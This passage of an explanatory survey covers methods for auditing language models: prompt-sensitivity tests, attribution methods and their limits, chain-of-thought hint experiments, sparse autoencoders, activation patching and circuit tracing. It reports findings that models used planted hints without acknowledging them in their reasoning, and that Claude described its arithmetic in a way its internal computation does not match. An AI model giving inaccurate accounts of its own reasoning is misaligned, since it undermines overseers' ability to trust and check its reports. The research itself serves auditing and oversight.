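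### Comparing many answers at once

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents distribution-based sensitivity analysis, a method for free-text answers that needs only black-box access to the model. It measures how sensitive the model's output is to each word in a prompt.

1. Find a few close substitutes. The researchers asked GPT-4 for synonyms, so "defendant" became "accused", "respondent" or "litigant".
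2. Put each substitute into the prompt in turn, leaving the other words alone, and collect many answers to the original prompt and to each altered one. Their published code asks for 40 answers by default.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Two answers that give the same advice in different words should then count as nearly identical.
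4. Calculate the energy distance between the two sets of answers, E = 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the average distance among the new ones. If the substitute made no difference, E should be close to 0.
5. Test whether E could be due to chance. The program pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates E, 500 times over. The p-value is the share of these random splits with an E at least as large as the real one.
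6. Average the distances and p-values over all the substitutes, and over every place where the word occurs.

A prompt with 60 different words, three substitutes for each and 40 answers to each version would need about 7,200 answers.

One example from Rauba and colleagues is a contract for AI software. The answers depended most on terms such as "agreement", "California" and "AI software", and hardly at all on "product" or "governed". They conclude that the model attends to the critical terms. That conclusion is less certain because "product" has close synonyms, while any replacement for "California" changes the contract. They acknowledge that some substitutes are closer to the original word than others. In another example, advice on a criminal case was sensitive to the person's name, which should be irrelevant. This finding is more useful because it gives an auditor a specific problem to investigate.

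The clinical example is a note about a 45-year-old man with worsening breathlessness and swollen legs. None of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which the researchers take as confirmation that the model is stable. This is weak confirmation, because a test with few answers can miss a real effect, and replacing words with synonyms does not test whether the diagnosis would change if the patient had different symptoms. Averaging the p-values can also hide a large effect. If one substitute changes the advice completely and two do nothing, the average may look unremarkable, and it no longer has the usual meaning of a p-value.

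Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings from seven models. The rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They interpret the low correlations as a difference between models, but noise would also lower them, especially for a prompt where no word has a clear effect.

The method changes one word at a time from a single starting prompt, so, like any one-at-a-time test, it can't detect interactions between words. The paper leaves tests of word groups and a proper variance decomposition to future work.

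### How much the wording matters

Before attributing a changed decision to the postcode, an auditor needs to know how often the model's decisions change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Researchers call this tendency prompt sensitivity. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured it by paraphrasing the questions in eight standard tests and by adding typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant context. Human and AI judges checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

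Their analysis is very close to Sobol's. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. The variance of Y then splits in two:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | question]) + E[Var(Y | question)]

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large when rewording a question changes whether the model answers it correctly. The second term divided by the total is what simulation scientists would call the total-order index of the wording, with the question as the only other factor.

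This index was about a half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation they attribute to wording may be randomness in the answers, and they treat their figures as upper bounds.

The smallest Llama model's largest drop in accuracy was about 21 percentage points, when the researchers padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6 to 7 points when they made word-level changes such as typos. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

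The alterations also interacted. When the researchers applied two in succession to a small Qwen model, accuracy sometimes fell by about 45%, far more than with either alone, and the order mattered. Testing each alteration separately would not have shown these effects.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used white-box access to look for the cause of this sensitivity in models of up to about 4 billion parameters. The activations for two prompts with the same meaning grew further apart from layer to layer, although Liu and Chu had expected them to converge. Typos produced the largest gap, followed by formatting changes and then paraphrases. This is consistent with *Brittlebench*, where paraphrasing reduced most models' performance the least.

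Liu and Chu also crossed 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each test. In all but two of their models, the template explained more of the variation in the raw score of the next word than the question did. But a template can raise the raw scores of all the possible answers together without changing which one is highest.

These results mean the loan auditor's postcode test needs a control. If a new postcode changes 4% of decisions but an extra space changes 3%, the postcode result is weak evidence that the model is responding to the neighbourhood. The auditor should also check whether the changed decisions became approvals or refusals, because accidental changes are likely to go both ways, while a bias against certain areas would mostly produce refusals.

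### Interactions between parts of a prompt

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured the interactions between words directly. Their example is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner, though neither word means that alone. Let v be the model's score for the correct answer when only certain words are visible and a placeholder masks the rest. The interaction between the two words is

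I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

For a larger set of words S, the same pattern of adding and subtracting continues:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′), summed over every subset S′ of S

One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Masking every combination of 13 words requires running 8,192 versions of the prompt. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model from the right answer to a wrong one, which is all that output testing alone would have revealed. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the model seems to have missed the negation.

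In their tests, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign when the answer changed. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found less instability in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples.

They go further and treat the interactions as the model's internal logic, because the interactions add up exactly to the model's score on every masked prompt. That match follows from the way the formula adds and subtracts and would hold just as well for a lookup table, so it is not evidence about the inside of the network. Their finding that 3% to 5% of the interactions nearly reproduce the score is more informative because it could have been false, but it too describes only the function from inputs to outputs. The instability is still a warning that a model can give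 the same answer to two prompts but respond to them very differently once some of their words are missing.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Thousands of interactions are too many to read, so popular attribution methods reduce them to one score per input. SHAP does this with Shapley values, which economists devised for dividing a payoff fairly among people who earned it together. The method starts with every input unknown and reveals them one at a time. Each input's score is the change in the expected output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. While an input is unknown, the method averages the output over values for that input from a baseline, often the training data.

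Integrated gradients needs access to the model's gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

score of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

When all three factors in the earlier formula, Y = 2·X1 + X2·X3, equal 1 and the baseline is 0, revealing X1 always adds 2. Revealing X2 adds 1 if X3 is already revealed and nothing otherwise, so it adds ½ on average, and the same holds for X3. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, because the slope for X2 rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline. Both methods split the interaction equally between X2 and X3, and the scores of 2, ½ and ½ add up to 3, the model's output.

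Both methods are attractive because they satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

### What the scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties limit what attributions can reveal about a model. For example, let f(x) = x, and let the baseline be uniform on [−1, 1], so the average output is 0. At x = 0 the output is also 0, so completeness forces the attribution to be 0, even though any change in x changes the output. The constant model f(x) = 0, whose output never changes, gets the same attribution.

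| Model | Slope at x = 0 | Attribution at x = 0 | Output at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = −x | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The attribution correctly measures how far this value of x moves the output from its average. People make a mistake when they read an attribution near zero as meaning that x has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a *Nature* study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules made no difference to the survival results.

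The theorem concerns how a model's behaviour changes when one input changes slightly, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of a loan. It makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes some values outside the small neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

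Under these assumptions, take any two behaviours the person wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, and any rule that decides between them from a complete and linear attribution. Then, for the models on which the rule does worst,

P(correct when the model is rising) + P(correct when the model is falling) ≤ 1

A coin toss also gives a sum of 1. The proof relies on the baseline, which makes the attribution depend partly on how the model behaves far from the input being explained. One can therefore produce any attribution by changing the model's behaviour far from that input while keeping its behaviour nearby fixed. This means that a model whose output rises near the input can have the same scores as one whose output falls there.

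This is a worst-case result, and attributions for a linear model do identify its behaviour correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit applications, and three contained images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 examples. To find out how the networks actually responded, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

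SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, and none processed language. The theorem also does not directly cover inputs with only two values, such as a word that is either present or masked. Still, there is little reason to expect attributions to be more trustworthy for language models. Rauba and colleagues know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for free-text answers.

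Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know, then querying the model directly. In the table above, one extra query at x = 0.1 distinguishes all three models. They also calculate how many queries are needed for a harder task, detecting whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can alter the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries will find such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. For one input, their formula requires only five. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a language model's output isn't guaranteed to change slowly, since a stray quotation mark can alter it sharply.

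The theorem is therefore a reason to test inputs with a specific question in mind rather than rely on summary scores. For example, a refused applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help should ask the bank to rerun the application with a higher income.

### Hints and the chain of thought

When researchers vary the prompt, they can observe the chain of thought as well as the answer, and test whether it includes what influenced that answer. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so they check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

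Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. They also trained models with reinforcement learning that made them exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, with 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these runs, a written hint appeared to change the answer, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size. It also varied with the hint used and with who judged whether the model had acknowledged it.

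| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
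| "Unauthorised access revealed this answer" | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures for the professor hint differ so much because the keyword search counts any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor and work through the problem without acknowledging that the hint determined its answer. Acknowledgement rates therefore depend on the experiment as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judge and updates to the model may all have contributed.

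Prompt sensitivity is a further difficulty because a model may switch answers for reasons unrelated to what the hint says. Young also reordered the options to put the target first, without a written hint, and the models switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. The hint about an earlier conversation produced only 650 switches in the same number of runs, so a noticeable share of them could be accidental, with no influence from the hint for the model to report.

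Users may see the hint acknowledged even less often than these figures suggest. In a rougher keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning text about 87.5% of the time and in their final answers about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young regards this as systematic suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an auditor who sees only final answers would miss most mentions of the hint.

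*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tests its claim that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. The researchers took chains that did not mention the hint and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. In those cases the model was using its written reasoning, even though it left out the hint. In a separate analysis, part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through such chains.

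They also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it reached nearly 90% for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. With hints in metadata or visual markings, extra samples made little difference. The 90% figure is less reassuring because most users read only one chain. If every chain had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would be enough to reach nearly 90%.

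These experiments can show that a chain of thought left out something that mattered, but not that it is complete, because they check only for influences that the tester inserted. If the loan model relies on postcodes and testers vary only a hint about the branch manager's opinion, they will not discover that reliance.

### Resampling single sentences

A model reads its own chain of thought as it writes, so a tester can also treat each sentence as a factor. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues stop the model partway through its reasoning and let it continue many times. In one set of runs they keep a given sentence, and in the other they remove it and let the model write a new one in its place. The difference between the two sets measures the sentence's influence.

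Suppose the loan model writes, "Property values in this area are uncertain." If it refuses the loan in 80 of 100 runs with that sentence and in 50 of 100 without it, the sentence raised the chance of refusal by 30 percentage points. To measure the sentence's effect on a later one, the researchers count how often the later sentence, or one very like it, appears in each set of runs and subtract one rate from the other.

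A model will often replace a deleted sentence with another that means the same, which makes the original look unimportant. Researchers can restrict the comparison to replacements with a different meaning, but the estimates become unreliable when there are fewer than about ten of these.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) identifies influential sentences in another way, by measuring how much the network attends to them when generating later parts of the reasoning. Many of these sentences planned the next step or reconsidered an earlier one, without adding a fact or a calculation. An auditor who read the loan model's reasoning only for facts about the applicant might miss a remark such as "Let me check the collateral again", even though it led to the refusal.

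Resampling requires access to the raw chain of thought and the ability to edit it, and many developers do not allow this. It gives better evidence than reading the chain because it measures how each sentence affected the text that followed. A tester can use it to trace the refusal back to the sentence about property values, but not to explain why the network wrote that sentence. The tester can check whether the postcode prompted it by changing the postcode and counting how often the sentence appears, but this does not show how the network gets from the postcode to the sentence.

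## Features, circuits and what reading them shows

To follow the loan model's decision from the postcode to the refusal, a researcher needs white-box access and a way to interpret the activations. The obvious units to study are neurons, the elements of an MLP layer that each produce one activation. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so an auditor who found one active on every refusal would still not know what it represented. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own number.

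### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

Imagine a tiny network that has two activations with which to represent three facts about an applicant. It could space three directions evenly around a circle:

poor neighbourhood = (1, 0)

heavy debts = (−0.5, 0.87)

unsteady income = (−0.5, −0.87)

An activation of (−1, 1.74) is then twice the "heavy debts" direction. Reading the two numbers separately would be confusing, because all three facts affect the first number. The decomposition is also ambiguous, because the activation (1, 0) could be one unit of "poor neighbourhood", or two units of it plus one each of the other two. Researchers prefer the shorter description because they assume that only a few features apply to any one piece of text.

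A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that searches for such directions automatically. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure to train theirs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. They used 500 million tokens, and each token gave a list x of 2,304 numbers.
2. Convert x into a much longer list z, which had 73,728 entries in this case. The formula is z = f(W·x + b), where W and b are adjustable numbers and f sets most of the entries to zero.
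3. Try to rebuild x from z. Each entry of z has its own direction d, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its entry, plus a constant.
4. Adjust all the numbers to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily.

5. Label each feature by looking at the texts on which its entry is largest. If they all concern house prices, a researcher might call it a "house prices" feature.

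This training gives the autoencoder no information about which features the language model actually uses. Researchers infer that a direction is meaningful because it helps reconstruct the activations from only a few features at a time and because the texts that activate it have something in common. A person or another AI model writes the label by summarizing those texts, so it may miss other things the feature responds to.

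### Testing a component by patching it

A feature might be active on every refusal without contributing to any of them. Activation patching tests whether it contributes, by changing an activation and watching the output. In the loan case the procedure would be:

1. Run the application with the postcode that leads to approval, and save the activations.
2. Run the version with the postcode that leads to refusal.
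3. Run the refused version again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved from the approved version. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the score for "approve" has risen relative to the score for "refuse".

If the refusal turns into an approval, the component carries information that the verdict depends on, at least for this pair of applications. The researcher can repeat the test for every component in the network.

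Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave a simpler example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. A researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth plays, but gives one part of the network the activations it would have had if the question were about Michael Jordan. The answer will change only if that part contains the relevant knowledge. Neuroscientists cannot do this experiment because they cannot rerun a brain with only one thing changed.

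Nanda also described how such experiments can mislead. One research group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower, which suggested that the edit had replaced the fact. But when later researchers wrote that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". In Nanda's view, the edit may have overridden the old fact with a much stronger signal without removing it. The edit had controlled the output, but the original results fitted both accounts of what it did inside the network.

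### Patching as sensitivity analysis

In patching, a researcher changes one quantity, reruns the model and measures the change in output. Patching is therefore sensitivity analysis with activations as the factors, as Scholbeck and colleagues' broad definition of "input" would imply. It also has the same weaknesses as one-at-a-time testing. If two components both carry the postcode and either is enough to cause a refusal, patching them separately will make both look irrelevant.

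Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, make the connection explicit by applying Sobol's indices to the inside of a language model. They divided GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, into 24 components, one attention block and one MLP for each layer. The output Y was the model's raw score for the correct next word minus its score for a wrong alternative. For each of 500 prompts they did two experiments on every component. In the swap, they replaced its activation at the last word of the prompt with the one from a different prompt, called the donor. In the other, they set the activation to zero. This gives two indices:

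swap index = E[(Y − Y after swap)²] / (2 · Var(Y))

zero index = E[(Y − Y after zeroing)²] / (2 · Var(Y))

Both have the same form as the hydrologist's estimate of a total-order index. Guo and colleagues then subtract:

δ = swap index − zero index

A positive δ means that replacing the activation with the wrong content does more damage than removing it, so the component is passing on information that the answer depends on. A negative δ means that removing the activation does more damage, so the network depends more on the component having some ordinary activity than on what that activity contains.

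GPT-2 correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with its output from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from 1st to 95th place. Standard methods had given little sign that this component mattered. On factual questions, it ranked 9th of 24 components by the effect of zeroing it, 11th by how much it adds directly to the answer's score, and 13th by a gradient-based method. It ranked first in the Interchange-Sobol analysis, with a swap index of about 0.18 and a zero index of about 0.08, a difference (δ) of 0.103 and a ratio of 2.31.

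To find out what information the component carried, Guo and colleagues chose donors that shared either the original prompt's subject (such as Yahoo! Tech) or its relation (such as "is owned by"). A swap should do little damage if the donor shares the information that the component carries.

| Donor prompt | Swap index, first-layer MLP | Swap index, tenth-layer attention |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
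| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | Little change |

The early MLP therefore mainly carries what the prompt asks about the subject, and the late attention block carries the subject's identity. An auditor with black-box access could show that the answer depends on both, but could not tell which stage of the computation carries each.

The result is specific to the task. When the model instead had to identify which of two people a sentence referred to, δ for the early MLP became negative and the late attention blocks carried the content instead. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer and larger model, the most important early component for facts was an attention block. A component's index depends on the prompts and donors, just as a flood model's indices depend on the ranges the modeller chose.

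Dependence between factors is a problem here too, as it was for postcodes and incomes. Combining an activation from one prompt with the remaining activations from another may put the network in a state it never enters in normal use. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in output score and in how much each layer contributed to it. They also discarded any component with an index above 1, which is impossible for a true Sobol index. To test their method, they kept only the two components it ranked highest for factual questions and zeroed the other 22. The model then answered 70% of questions correctly, compared with 57% when they kept the top two from the zeroing method.

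Input testing and patching therefore differ less in their logic than in which variables the researcher can change. A black-box tester can change only the text, while a white-box tester can also change the model's intermediate results, and so can break the path from postcode to refusal into stages. However, these intermediate results are unlabelled. A bank knows what a postcode is, but it can't interpret a finding about the first layer's MLP until someone has worked out what that MLP represents.

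### Joining features into a circuit

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed the current version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what the MLP layers will do with them. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
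2. Substitute the transcoder for the model's MLPs, which produces a "replacement model" built from features. The replacement is rough. In a small research model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.
3. For the prompt under study, add correction terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The outputs now match exactly, though nobody can interpret the correction terms.
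4. Calculate the direct influence of each feature s on each later feature t. It is the activity of s multiplied by the weight of the connection:

influence(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of the influences shown by the arrows leading to it.

5. Delete the features and arrows that contribute least to the answer. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and sacrifices about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
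6. Group similar features by hand, and label the groups.
7. Return to the original model, suppress one group at a time, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is activation patching again, with groups of features as the factors. This step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model and can only suggest what the original is doing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that Dallas is in. The model correctly answers "Austin". The graph contained a group of features for Texas, although the prompt never mentions Texas. When the researchers suppressed that group and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step towards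 naming the capital. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case in which the circuit differs from the model's own description of its method. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the prompt "calc: 36+59=". It answered 95 without writing any intermediate steps.

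The graph begins with features that extract properties of the two numbers, such as their approximate size and last digits. The computation then follows parallel paths. On one path, features for the rough sizes feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for the last digits activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature acts like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths finally combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

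Ameisen and colleagues checked this by interfering with each group of features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the rough-size path was mostly unaffected and the model answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was the one that adding 9 and 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 in 59, the same pattern would have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore explains the main structure of the computation but can't be used to predict every detail.

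Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows no sign of it. When the researchers traced the answer within this longer conversation, they found the same groups of features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately, through whatever weight changes made its answers more accurate.

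The explanation is a clear case of a plausible account that does not match the computation, although it came after the answer and so is not a chain of thought of the kind the hint experiments tested. Asking the model about more sums would not have revealed the mismatch so directly, since carrying the 1 also gives 95.

The table-like feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic citations, where nobody had asked for a sum. It was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the journal's volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This strengthens the case that the feature does arithmetic and is not tied to one form of question. Few people would have thought to test for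 this connection using only the model's inputs and outputs.

These examples are successes chosen from a larger number of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. The method also fixes the attention patterns in advance, so it doesn't show why attention moved information from one place to another. For the loan model, it could therefore miss the step that directs attention to the postcode.

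According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found a weakness by testing transcoders on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders sometimes turned a computation with several sequential steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. The usual penalty for having many active features encouraged this, because the flattened version can use fewer of them. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models.

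This bias casts more doubt on the direct route from Dallas to Austin than on the step through Texas, since flattening removes intermediate steps rather than adding them. It also makes the parallel paths in the addition circuit less certain. But other researchers, who studied individual neurons without a transcoder, had already concluded that language models add by combining rough and exact rules of thumb.

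### Whether the features are real

The sparse autoencoder was the field's main tool for several years, but recent tests have been discouraging. If its features are real parts of the language model's computation, an autoencoder retrained from a different random starting point should find them again. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features appeared in both training runs.

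Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many of them autoencoders could recover. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 features, and some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. These three found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. The fourth design recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% of them, while the other three found almost none. The failure on rare features matters for auditing because dangerous behaviour is likely to be rare.

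No such list of true features exists for real language models, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues examined whether those tests can be used to distinguish a good autoencoder from a bad one. They trained versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random, or nearly so, throughout.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
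| How well labels predict when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying because researchers often treat a successful intervention as proof that a feature is genuine, and here the partly random features worked as well as the trained ones. The partly random features still had some room to learn, however. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means that two directions are identical. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the starting point. The experiment shows that the usual tests are too easy to pass, but not that trained features are meaningless.

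*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence. It measured how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to uncommon details of wording. In an experiment with artificial data, some features failed to reappear individually, but the group of directions they belonged to did reappear. Two autoencoders can therefore divide the same part of the activations differently. The loan auditor should train several autoencoders and rely on a "neighbourhood" feature only if it keeps appearing.

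Even a stable feature may not be the best way to detect a concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also cites work in which logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, detected concepts in activations better than autoencoder features did. That classifier still requires white-box access, so its success counts only against autoencoder features as a way of reading activations.

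### A standard for full understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, has proposed a way to decide when someone fully understands a network. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks for testing this approach. ARC treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's performance deduced from its structure without running it on examples. ARC then judges the estimate by surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained.

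Surprise is measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss, and ten bits is the surprise of calling ten in a row, which happens about once in a thousand attempts. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise that remains after it

Training searches through possible weights for ones that perform well, so it accounts for a certain number of bits of apparent coincidence. ARC says an explanation counts as full understanding when its total surprise is no larger than that number. If the total is much larger, the explanation lists coincidences without giving the reason for them.

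ARC's best-understood example is a network with ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and must report the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a perfect version of the network that is easier to follow. After reading both inputs, this version holds two internal numbers, x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by 0. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the internal numbers are 2 and 0. The final step gives the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2, so the network picks the 3. If the inputs are 5 and 3, the internal numbers and the scores swap, and the network picks the second position.

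The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Its final comparison always has the form a₀·x₀ − a₁·x₁, but a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions they are unequal in a direction that cannot cause an error. In the other two they must be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. ARC deduced from this an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 for inputs drawn from a normal distribution, which is very close to the measured rate.

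| What ARC had to check | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten weights is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the other two regions | about 22 |
| **Total** | **about 40** |

The explanation leaves almost no surprise, because the calculation is essentially exact. ARC considers it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas measuring such a low error rate by trying inputs would take tens of thousands of runs.

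This advantage over testing disappears quickly as networks grow. The next network ARC studied has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to produce estimates about as efficient as random testing, and it thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network.

Researchers could only partly explain a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what 5 of its 16 internal numbers do. One holds the largest input seen before the latest one, and several others compare the latest input with the largest of a selection of earlier ones. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 internal numbers are densely connected to one another, and the researchers could not match them to parts of the handmade network. They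 also could not calculate how much their approximations affected the result.

A black-box tester can therefore estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network more efficiently than ARC could by analysing its structure. ARC wrote that even matching the efficiency of random sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Readers who took up the challenge have described more of the network's behaviour, largely by observing its activations, but this falls short of deducing its accuracy from the weights.

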